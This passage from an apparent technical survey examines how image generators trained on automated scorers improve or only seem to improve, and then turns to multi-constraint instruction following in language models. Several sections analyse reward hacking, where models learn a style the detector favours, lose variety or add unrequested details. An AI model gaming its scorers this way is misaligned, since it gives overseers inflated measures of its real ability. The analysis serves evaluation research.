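GenEval's detector checks counts, colours and positions directly, so it seems a safer reward than a score for general appeal. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts generated with GenEval's scripts, after removing any that matched the test prompts. On prompts about colour or position, a picture earned part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position.

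*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced DGPO, a faster method that uses the same reward. It splits each group into pictures with positive advantages and the rest, weights each picture by the size of its advantage, and applies a loss much like Diffusion-DPO's to the two sets. This approach needs no random steps, and training on GenEval was nearly 30 times as fast.

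The table shows GenEval scores out of 100. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others.

| Task | Original model | Flow-GRPO | DGPO | Original, unseen objects | Flow-GRPO, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Two objects | 78 | 99 | 99 | 73 | 94 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 | 97 | 53 | 86 |
| Colour | 81 | 92 | 95 | 87 | 97 |
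| Position | 24 | 99 | 99 | 26 | 84 |
| Colour binding | 52 | 86 | 91 | 47 | 77 |
| Average | 63 | 95 | 97 | 64 | 90 |

These gains are far larger than those from preference tuning, and most of them carry over to new objects, though less well to new numbers. A model trained on two to four objects got 48% of requests for five or six right, up from 13% before training. The improvement is large, but the result suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the numbers it was trained on.

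Results were similar on T2I-CompBench++, which uses different prompts and scorers. Flow-GRPO raised the score for two-dimensional spatial relations such as "left of" from 28.5 to 54.5, for numbers from 59.3 to 67.5 and for colour from 79.9 to 83.8. Of the two categories that were not part of the training, shape rose from 56.7 to 61.3 and texture fell from 73.4 to 72.4.

The GenEval scores are suspiciously high. In the GenEval audit, the detector's errors limited the best models to scores of 80 to 87, although people judged nearly all their pictures correct. A model that scores 95 or 97 has therefore probably learned not only to draw the right objects but to draw them in a style the detector recognises. That style would transfer to unseen objects and raise their scores too, because the same detector scores them.

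These scores don't show how much of the gain is real. Further gains on the same scale won't show it either, since *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that later methods also score between 95 and 97.

### The price of leaving the original model

The term βD penalises the squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the original's. Liu and colleagues trained with and without it, then measured image quality on DrawBench's more varied prompts. Their measures included DeQA, a model that rates distortion and loss of detail, and ImageReward, which, like PickScore, predicts human preferences.

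| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Flow-GRPO, with penalty | 95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| DGPO | 97 | 5.31 | 4.03 | 1.08 | 22.41 |

The two Flow-GRPO models have similar GenEval scores, but the one trained without the penalty produces much worse pictures. With the penalty, image quality falls only slightly and the preference scores hold or improve, although training takes longer. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

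The quality scores may also miss some of the damage. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* describes the pictures from Flow-GRPO as seriously degraded, yet in its own table DGPO and Flow-GRPO have nearly the same quality scores. The paper may show unusually bad examples from Flow-GRPO, or the scores may miss defects that people notice. A reward may also barely change when pictures get visibly worse. In an experiment on rendering text, one version of DGPO also trained on the final, low-noise steps of its rough ten-step pictures and picked up their flaws. The pictures looked far worse, but text accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%.

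Variety is even harder to monitor. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward and dropped the penalty, all the quality scores in the table rose above the original model's. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost the same picture. A scorer that rates one picture at a time can't detect this. Liu and colleagues don't measure variety, and they rely on example pictures to show both that it was lost and that the penalty preserves it.

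### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different rewards on the same model. They trained the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four:

- HPS, a model of human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector.
- ORM, a multimodal language model further trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
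- HPS and the detector together.

The researchers also tracked scores that weren't part of the reward. Rewarding HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The colours became vivid and unrealistic, and after about 1,200 steps the scores began to collapse. Rewarding the detector or ORM score raised both of those scores but lowered human-preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre and little else. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong.

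Other measures of overall quality and prompt match, including PickScore and VQAScore, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. So each reward mostly improved its own measure and closely related ones.

All four trained models drew structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. In each pair, people had judged that one picture had artifacts and the other didn't. The table shows how often each scorer gave the picture without artifacts the higher score. A tie counts as half right, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

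| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

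HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS always scored one picture higher, and nearly half the time it was the wrong one. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it still counts a bent racket as a racket, but it scored the right picture higher in 46 of the other 59. Training on HPS can therefore encourage artifacts, while training on the detector mostly neither rewards nor penalizes them.

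Hong and colleagues propose a new scorer, ArtifactReward. They ask an existing vision-language model whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They didn't retrain that model, but they used a program to refine the question. The program tested the question on about 200 labelled pictures, had a language model examine the mistakes and reword it, and kept the wordings that worked best. If those pictures overlap with the 202 pairs, the 0.80 overstates how well the scorer works.

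They then added ArtifactReward to each of the existing rewards. GPT-4o judged the results on WISE, a benchmark that requires some general knowledge, such as which food belongs to the Mid-Autumn Festival. The table gives scores out of 100 for consistency with the prompt and for realism, listing the small version of Janus-Pro (1 billion parameters) before the large one (7 billion).

| Reward | Small, consistency | Small, realism | Large, consistency | Large, realism |
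|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.2 | 35.5 | 43.4 | 54.7 |
| HPS | 29.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 30.0 | 57.6 | 42.6 | 66.1 |
| Detector | 29.1 | 41.0 | 44.5 | 51.7 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 31.5 | 55.5 | 44.7 | 63.0 |
| ORM | 32.1 | 47.5 | 44.2 | 58.0 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 33.4 | 56.0 | 46.7 | 63.6 |
| HPS + detector | 31.9 | 48.1 | 47.8 | 57.0 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 33.4 | 57.7 | 47.8 | 64.7 |

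ArtifactReward raised realism by 5 to 19 points in every case but raised consistency by at most 2.5 points, so it mainly makes pictures look more plausible, with little change in how well they match the prompt. Aesthetic scores fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, probably because the colours became less vivid.

The same table weakens the paper's account of reward hacking. On the small model, every reward improved both consistency and realism over the untrained version, even without ArtifactReward, but on the large model HPS lowered both. The pictures of bent rackets and merged bodies show that artifacts remained after training, but Hong and colleagues didn't have people count artifacts before and after, so the study doesn't establish that the rewards made them more common. ArtifactReward's scores also come from a model, and a generator trained on them long enough might learn to exploit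 them too.

### Sunsets that no prompt requested

A single score shows that a picture failed but not which requirement it missed. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train on a written criticism. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the model draws three. A critic, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, rewrites the prompt to stress the right number. Earlier methods trained the generator to respond to the original prompt as it would to the rewritten one. But the critic also adds details, such as a mossy log in golden sunset light, so the generator learned those as well.

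Their method, Hindsight Twins, cancels the additions:

1. The critic writes a fuller description of the scene with a blank in place of the failed phrase.
2. The program fills the blank once with the correction ("four brown monkeys") and once with the error ("three brown monkeys"). Call the results r and r′.
3. A copy of the generator predicts the velocity v, the direction from picture to noise (which the generator follows backwards to make a picture), for the same noisy picture under each description. The log and the sunset are in both, so subtracting one prediction from the other leaves mainly the effect of the number.
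4. The program adds this difference to the prediction for the original prompt c, which gives the target v(c) + 2λσ[v(r) − v(r′)], and trains the generator towards it. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and the noise level σ gives more weight to the early steps, where the layout forms.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 on 800 new prompts in the style of *GenEval 2* and tested it on the official 800. The geometric Soft-TIFA score rose from 31.8 to 49.0. The official judge and the critic are both Qwen models, so shared errors could have inflated the gain. Li and colleagues therefore had InternVL3.5-38B, a model from another developer, answer the same questions. Based on its answers, the score rose from 48.8 to 62.8, which confirms most of the improvement.

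They also compared Hindsight Twins with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that uses only the share of questions a picture passes. With one picture per prompt, DiffusionNFT made the model worse according to both judges. This setup puts DiffusionNFT at a disadvantage because it is designed to compare several pictures. In an easier version of the test, where training used the test prompts, DiffusionNFT with four pictures per prompt raised the official score from 31.8 to 37.8 and InternVL's from 48.8 to 53.5. Hindsight Twins reached 48.8 and 62.3 in the same version with one picture per prompt.

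To look for unrequested changes, Li and colleagues used InternVL to check every test picture for sunset lighting, cold blue light, the look of an old film photograph and a plain background. They then told the critic to put a sunset in every rewrite. With that critic, an earlier method that contrasts the full rewrite with a description of the error raised Qwen-Image-2512's Soft-TIFA score from 31.8 to 37.6, but it also raised the sunset rate from 1.4% to 98.6%. The Soft-TIFA questions never mention lighting, so the score did not reveal this change. With Hindsight Twins, the score rose to 49.3 and the sunset rate stayed low, at 1.2%.

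The probe also found that backgrounds became plainer after training, a change Li and colleagues present as a strength. With the ordinary critic, Hindsight Twins raised the share of plain backgrounds in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures from 62% to 76%, and to 83% with more training. No prompt specified emptier scenes. The detector-trained Janus-Pro models also shifted toward plain backgrounds, which probably make objects easier to draw and check.

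### Five tests

These studies suggest five ways to tell whether training has repaired a failure or concealed it:

1. **A second judge.** A scorer with a different design and training, and no part in the reward, should find a similar gain.
2. **Human labels.** People should check the trained model's pictures atom by atom, because two judge models can share a mistake.
3. **Unseen kinds of demand.** A model that trained on counts and positions should also hold steady or improve on shapes and actions. Language models can overfit in the same way to the kinds of text constraint they trained on.
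4. **More atoms than in training.** A model that has learned to count and place objects should keep more of its skill on long prompts than one that has learned to satisfy short templates.
5. **Unchanged quality and variety.** The pictures should look as good as before and differ from each other as much as before.

The table applies them to the main results.

| Test | Flow-GRPO | DGPO | Janus-Pro rewards | Hindsight Twins |
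|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge | Partly: gains on a benchmark with other scorers | Partly: preference scores rose | Yes, with mixed results | Yes, gain confirmed |
| Human labels | None | None in the main results | Only on pairs for testing scorers | None |
| Unseen kinds of demand | Shape rose, texture fell slightly | None in the main results | Consistency on general-knowledge prompts mostly rose | Shape rose on all three generators |
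| More atoms than in training | None | None in the main results | None | None |
| Quality | Held with the penalty | Held | Mixed | Held, but backgrounds became plainer |
| Variety | Examples only | Not measured | Described, not measured | Not measured |

Flow-GRPO's improvement in placing objects is the best evidence of repair. It carried over to unseen objects and nearly doubled the score on a separate benchmark, and drawing objects in a style the detector recognizes more easily is unlikely, on its own, to put a dog on the correct side of a bench. Hindsight Twins has the best evidence for attributes. In the version trained on the test prompts, attribute accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points and count accuracy by 7 or 8, by both judges' scores. Position accuracy rose by about one point or less, so the two methods repaired different things.

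The most serious gap is that none of the studies had people check whether the trained models' pictures matched their prompts. The comparison with people on *UniGenBench++* showed that judge models mark many unmet demands as met, and training on a judge's scores favors the pictures it wrongly accepts. A judge's error rate on ordinary pictures may therefore understate its error rate on pictures from a model trained on its scores. Having people check a few hundred pictures from before and after training, without knowing which were which, would cost little compared with the 24 graphics processors that Flow-GRPO used.

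Longer prompts would be another demanding test. GenEval's colour-binding prompts have four atoms, and Flow-GRPO's model passes 86% of them. If errors are independent, the model meets about 96% of atoms and would therefore pass 77% of seven-atom prompts. Even half that pass rate would be well above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's 13.5% on prompts with seven to ten atoms.

*GenEval 2* could be used for such a test, but researchers have begun to train on its template. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) generated 20,000 training prompts from that template before testing on the official 800, and Li and colleagues trained on prompts of every length from three to ten atoms. To test on longer prompts than those used in training, researchers would have to train only on the short prompts and hold out the long ones.

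## Rewriting, retrying and drawing with code

An image system can follow prompts better without retraining its generator. A language model can rewrite the prompt, a checker can reject bad pictures and request new ones, or a coding model can write a program that draws the scene. Each method takes over a different part of the work, so its gains help show which part was failing.

### Rewriting the prompt

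Kamath and colleagues had people check pictures from the original *GenEval 2* prompts and from GPT-4o's longer versions. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Atoms met, original | Atoms met, rewritten | Whole prompts met, original | Whole prompts met, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
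| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

FLUX.1-dev's whole-prompt score nearly doubled, but this doesn't mean that the model got better at combining demands, because the product rule predicts a score of about 27% at its new atom-level accuracy. Gemini's gain is small enough to be chance. Gemini may already interpret short prompts well enough that a longer version adds little.

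Rewriting had a much larger effect on the very hard prompts of *GenOlympiad*. Hu and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on prompts that require a calculation, and from 30.4 to 62.2 on prompts about written text.

A rewriter can turn the prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131 into a request for sixteen dice showing six and seven showing five, solving the arithmetic before the generator starts. That is fine for a user, who only wants the right picture, but the score of 33.0 measures the two models together and is weak evidence of what the generator can do alone.

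PromptEnhancer-32B, a model trained specifically to rewrite image prompts, raised the score only to 15.1. This fits the finding in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) that rewriters with more knowledge and better reasoning bring larger gains. But the two rewriters in *GenOlympiad* also had different instructions, which may explain some of the gap.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol didn't help on spatial prompts. The strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, which could be chance, and the relaxed score hardly changed. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) reports a similar limit with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rewriter. Rewriting helped with positions, comparisons and layouts, but did little for objects that partly hide each other or face a particular way. Clearer wording can't help much if the generator can't draw the arrangement.

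Rewriting a prompt can also introduce errors. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes rewrites that read well but lead to a wrong picture, for instance because they leave it unclear which object a property belongs to. In its method, a model examines the picture, finds the phrase that caused the failure and corrects only that phrase.

### Moving the rewriter into the text encoder

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) separates two kinds of prompt. Elaboration prompts state what the image should show and only need more detail. Reasoning prompts leave something to infer, such as "a cherry tree in winter", for which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew spring blossoms. Rewriting the prompts with a large language model raised the share of requirements met from 37.7% to 50.8% on reasoning prompts, but only from 69.3% to 72.1% on elaboration prompts.

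They then trained the text encoder to do the rewriter's job and left the generator unchanged. For a plain prompt p and its rewrite p′, training reduces

‖v(z, E_new(p)) − v(z, E(p′))‖²,

where z is the unfinished picture, E(p′) is the encoding of the rewrite, E_new is the encoder in training, and v is the direction in which the generator changes the picture. The plain prompt thus comes to steer the generator as the rewrite would. A second term gives the words that the rewrite adds, such as "bare" and "snow-covered", places of their own in the encoding.

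The new encoder matched the rewriter on elaboration prompts and recovered 41% of the rewriter's gain on reasoning prompts. The same generator could therefore draw bare branches once the encoding contained them, so this part of the failure came before drawing began. But about 28% of requirements on elaboration prompts remained unmet with either method. Those prompts already state what the picture should contain, so many of the remaining failures probably arise in the drawing.

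### How far retrying can go

Suppose a generator gets a prompt right 30% of the time. Five tries all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so 83% of the time at least one picture is right. Someone who could always pick out a correct picture would raise success from 30% to 83% without changing the generator.

An automatic checker makes mistakes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are correct, and the checker passes 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. It then accepts 285 correct pictures and 70 incorrect ones, so about 80% of the accepted pictures (285 of 355) are correct.

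Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, give a general formula for a system that stops at the first accepted picture. If a is the chance that one try is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of accepting a right picture within R tries is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^R].

With a = 0.285, s = 0.355 and up to five tries, the system accepts a correct picture in 71% of cases and a wrong one in 18%. In the remaining 11%, it rejects all five pictures and returns the best of them. It makes 2.5 tries on average.

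Extra tries can't raise the success rate above a/s, which is 80% here. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which false acceptances have little effect when there are few tries, but success reaches a ceiling when there are many.

The ceiling is lowest on prompts the generator usually fails, which is where users most need help. If the generator succeeds only 5% of the time, the same checker correctly passes 4.75% of tries and wrongly passes 9.5%, so two-thirds of the accepted pictures are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics problems, where an answer that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be a false positive.

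### Retries or agents?

Many recent systems use an agent that plans, rewrites the prompt, checks the generator's picture and tries again. Developers usually compare such a system with a single picture from the generator, so some of the gain may come just from having several tries.

Xu and colleagues compared published agents with plain retries of the original prompt, using a small checking model. On GenEval, retries did about as well as OctoT2I, an agent that chooses among five generators (96.2% against 96%). Retries also beat GenPilot, an agent that searches for better prompts, by 82% to 70%. The checking model may have had an advantage, since its developers trained it for GenEval.

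On *GenEval 2*, by contrast, the generator Z-Image-Turbo scored 30.4 on the geometric version of Soft-TIFA with one try, and up to five tries with the checker added only 4.2 points, because the checker rarely accepted pictures for long prompts. Picking the best of five pictures by Soft-TIFA score gave 48.7. No method that only selects among those five pictures can score higher, yet an agent called GEMS reportedly scored 63.5 with the same generator. The numbers come from different papers, so the settings may differ, but planning and rewriting probably account for at least 12 points of GEMS's gain.

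The 48.7 is itself inflated, because the same score was used to choose the pictures and to grade them. Choosing by score can favor pictures that the scorer overrates, just as training on the score can. *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". When ImageReward was used for both choosing and grading, the picture it scored highest had a banana in it.

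### EPIC: check each demand, then repair

Mun and colleagues' system, EPIC, uses the list of failed demands to decide what to do next. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", it works as follows:

1. A language model turns the prompt into a fixed list of demands and writes up to eight rewrites.
2. The generator, FLUX.2 klein, draws a picture from one of the rewrites.
3. Separate tools check the demands. A detector finds and counts the bicycles and cows, an image-text model compares a crop of each object with words such as "white bicycle", and a depth estimator checks which objects are in front. Each demand comes out as satisfied, violated or uncertain.
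4. If every demand is satisfied, EPIC normally stops.
5. If the failure is local, EPIC edits the picture. It can add a missing bicycle, remove one extra cow or recolour an object. If the cows are in front, it starts again from another rewrite, because that error usually needs a new layout. It also starts again when edits keep failing.
6. After 32 runs of the generator or editor, it returns the best picture so far.

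The list stays fixed, so a mistaken check can't change the requirements for later pictures. Mun and colleagues compared EPIC with choosing the best of 32 pictures and with RAISE, an agent that revises its checklist as it goes. The table gives Soft-TIFA scores out of 100 on *GenEval 2*, and the last two columns are averages per prompt.

| Method | Whole prompt | Counts | Positions | Actions | Image runs | Seconds |
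|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 34.2 | 57.6 | 75.1 | 37.6 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Best of 32 | 41.6 | 61.6 | 80.4 | 44.8 | 32 | 153 |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 68.5 | 86.6 | 46.4 | 19.8 | 718 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 85.0 | 81.1 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 176 |

EPIC more than doubled the whole-prompt score but took about 40 times as long as drawing one picture. Its advantage over RAISE came from counting. A detector can count separate objects fairly well, and adding one more cow is much easier than drawing the right number in a single pass. Scores for actions improved little, and the checker was worst at recognising actions.

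Rewriting helped here too. Without it, the score fell to 59.7 even though EPIC used more image runs. Different wordings probably produce more varied pictures than different starting noise does.

An audit by GPT-5.6 Sol found that when EPIC's checker marked a demand as satisfied, it was right 92% of the time. But the checker marked only 62% of the demands that the pictures met as satisfied, so EPIC spent much of its effort on things that were already correct.

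These gains don't carry over well to ordinary prompts. On the 600 prompts of *UniGenBench++*, the average share of requirements met rose from 81.1% to 83.3%, which could be chance. On DrawBench, people comparing EPIC's pictures with single pictures judged EPIC's the better match to the prompt 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which could also be chance. *GenEval 2* prompts consist only of counts, properties and positions, which EPIC can list and check, but DrawBench prompts also include things such as styles and poses, which EPIC's lists often leave out.

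### Changing more than the prompt

An agent can also change how the generator runs. *COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image from connected steps. After a checker describes what is wrong with the image, the agent can assign words to particular regions, change the guidance weight, or add a component that alters the model's style. It also saves procedures that worked and reuses them on later prompts.

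With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and Z-Image-Turbo as the generator, the *GenEval 2* score rose from 41.9, for a single pass by the agent, to 62.0. With the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B as the agent, it rose only from 32.8 to 36.2, so the result depends heavily on the agent. Across all the benchmarks, only 39% of Claude's edits changed the prompt text. On *GenEval 2*, 27% of its edits set up regions or masks, which keep one object's properties from being applied to another.

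Some repairs made the picture worse. In one example with a clock and three glass pigs, the pigs disappeared on one attempt and the clock on another. The system therefore keeps the picture that has scored best so far on its own checker. Two annotators' average rating of the pictures for *GenEval 2* prompts rose from 3.58 to 4.36 out of 5, though the ratings combined visual quality with match to the prompt.

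### Drawing with code

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues also had two coding models write a web page whose JavaScript draws the requested picture. The table shows strict scores out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, once as a rewriter for GPT-Image-2.5 and once drawing with code.

| Kind of prompt | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewriting | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | GPT-6 Astra, code | Nano Banana Pro |
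|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 23.9 |
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 | 38.1 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 41.5 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 17.1 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 25.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 | 11.2 |

A drawing program stores explicitly what an image generator has to track implicitly. Each bicycle can be an entry in a list, with its own coordinates and its colour set to white, and the length of the list is the number of bicycles. The program puts one object in front of another by drawing it later. A cow can't pick up the bicycles' white unless the code contains a mistake.

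GPT-5.6 Sol interprets the prompt in both of its columns, so comparing them helps separate planning from drawing. On calculation and written text, its rewrites for GPT-Image-2.5 did about as well as its code, so the image model's errors there came mainly from working out what to draw. On spatial prompts, the code scored more than twice as high as the rewrites, probably because a program places objects at exact coordinates, while an image model only approximates a description. The comparison is imperfect because the rewriter followed a general template and may not have specified positions as precisely as code must.

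Pictures drawn with code can still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra failed about six in ten of the tasks, because it had to choose the right coordinates and draw recognisable objects. Drawing with code also means building every shape from instructions, which works better for dice and circuit diagrams than for fur, faces or evening light.

GPT-4.1 rated the pictures' appearance from 0 to 10. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 5.51 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, another leading image model, scored 4.62. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures as web pages, scored 4.61. The ratings may miss much of what people value in a photograph, since they barely separate Seedream's pictures from web page drawings.

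*GenClaw* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its agent first writes code for a sketch that fixes the number of objects, their positions and any text, and an image model then adds realistic detail. For a ball in front of a mirror, the code also calculates where the reflection belongs. The image model could still spoil the sketch when adding detail.

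## Language models given many constraints at once

Suppose a user asks a language model for a short essay about renewable energy and adds four constraints, the counterparts in text of an image prompt's atoms:

- The letter "e" appears nowhere.
- There are exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences.
- Every word has between one and eight letters.
- The words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" all appear.

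This example comes from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). The task is harder than it looks because the essay can't use "the" or name its own topic. But a short program can check the result by searching for the banned letter, counting paragraphs and sentences, measuring word lengths and looking for the three required words. Researchers call this verifiable instruction following. It avoids most of the judging errors that occur in scoring images, but a program checks only what its rules cover, so four lines of nonsense could pass.

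An essay with a single stray "the" meets three of the four constraints and fails the prompt.

### From IFEval to harder tests

IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this kind of test standard. It has 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words, and 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

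Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than the general skill. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. But Pyatkin and colleagues chose many of the new constraints because they were difficult, so overfitting to IFEval doesn't explain the whole drop.

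Other successors use a judge model to check requirements that a program can't check, such as tone. This can inflate scores. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which each prompt had ten instructions. A judge model passed 66% of the answers, while a program passed 21%.

### One to twelve constraints

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, tests how performance changes as the number of constraints grows. It has 36 types of constraint, including exact sentence counts, banned letters, tables, alphabetical order and sentences that state the response's own word count. A program draws one to twelve of them at random, rejects combinations that can't be satisfied together, and shuffles their order. Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, and programs made all 369,753 checks.

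The average success rate on single constraints fell gradually and was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1),

where k is the number of constraints in the prompt. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve within 0.2 percentage points on average. The share of prompts with every constraint met fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. At eight constraints, models still met about 41% of the individual constraints.

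The table shows the percentage of individual constraints that six of the models met. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model fully satisfied fewer than half of its prompts.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
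| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1 | 64.6 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The ranking also depends on how much each model was allowed to write. Most had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which a model that reasons at length can use up before it finishes its answer. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved with a higher limit, so its steep decline in the table is partly due to the limit.

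Vasileva compares the 0.922 with results from the image benchmark ConceptMix and concludes that images decline faster than text, but the results don't show this. The ConceptMix figures count only pictures that met every demand, so the matching text figure is the share of prompts fully met. By Vasileva's fit, that share falls to about 0.69 of its previous value with each added constraint. For DALL-E 3 on ConceptMix, the factor is about 0.68. The close match is probably a coincidence, because both numbers depend on which demands the designers chose.

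### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, which would make the chance of meeting all the constraints roughly the product of the separate rates. For eight constraints at 41% each, that product is 0.08%, but the observed rate was about 70 times higher.

Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their average is 50%, which implies a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸) of meeting all eight constraints. Calculating the chance for each model before averaging gives 43% for the first and almost zero for the second, so the true average is about 22%.

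Doing this with the published rates for all 15 models gives 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. This total is much closer to 5.7% but still far too low, so failures must also cluster within individual models' answers.

The next table shows this for the three models that coped with the most constraints. It gives the largest number of constraints at which each model still fully satisfied at least half of its prompts. The predictions are new calculations from each model's own rate at that number of constraints.

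| Model | Constraints | Single constraints met | Predicted prompts fully met | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8% | 40% | at least 50% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 80.2% | 33% | at least 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7% | 37% | at least 50% |

The other 12 models fell below half at exactly the number of constraints the product rule predicts, but that number was only one to three, where clustering can have little visible effect.

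Some clustering has an obvious cause. If an answer has the wrong number of sentences, it fails every constraint that depends on that number. A refusal fails most constraints, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed that were possible to satisfy. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the required answer tags more than half the time, so the program often checked its reasoning along with its answer. When the checked text contained only its answer, it tended to meet every constraint. If Gemini fully satisfied a quarter of its eight-constraint prompts, that alone would add 1.7 points to the 15-model average.

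Vasileva's main evidence for independence is the low correlation between failures, which averaged 0.067 across 601 pairs of constraints. However, the effect of small correlations adds up over eight constraints. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated trials, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises Claude 4.7 Opus's predicted chance of meeting all eight from 3.7% to 7.6%. Vasileva also took the median across models for each pair, which hides strong clustering in a few models.

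A second check in the paper compares the observed results with a prediction that assumes the constraints are independent. For prompts with one constraint, the two differ by 26 points, but the gap should be zero because there are no rates to multiply together. The prediction apparently used each constraint's average rate over prompts of all lengths, which is too low for short prompts.

Almost no pair of constraints was easier to meet together than separately, so choosing constraints that go well together won't help much.

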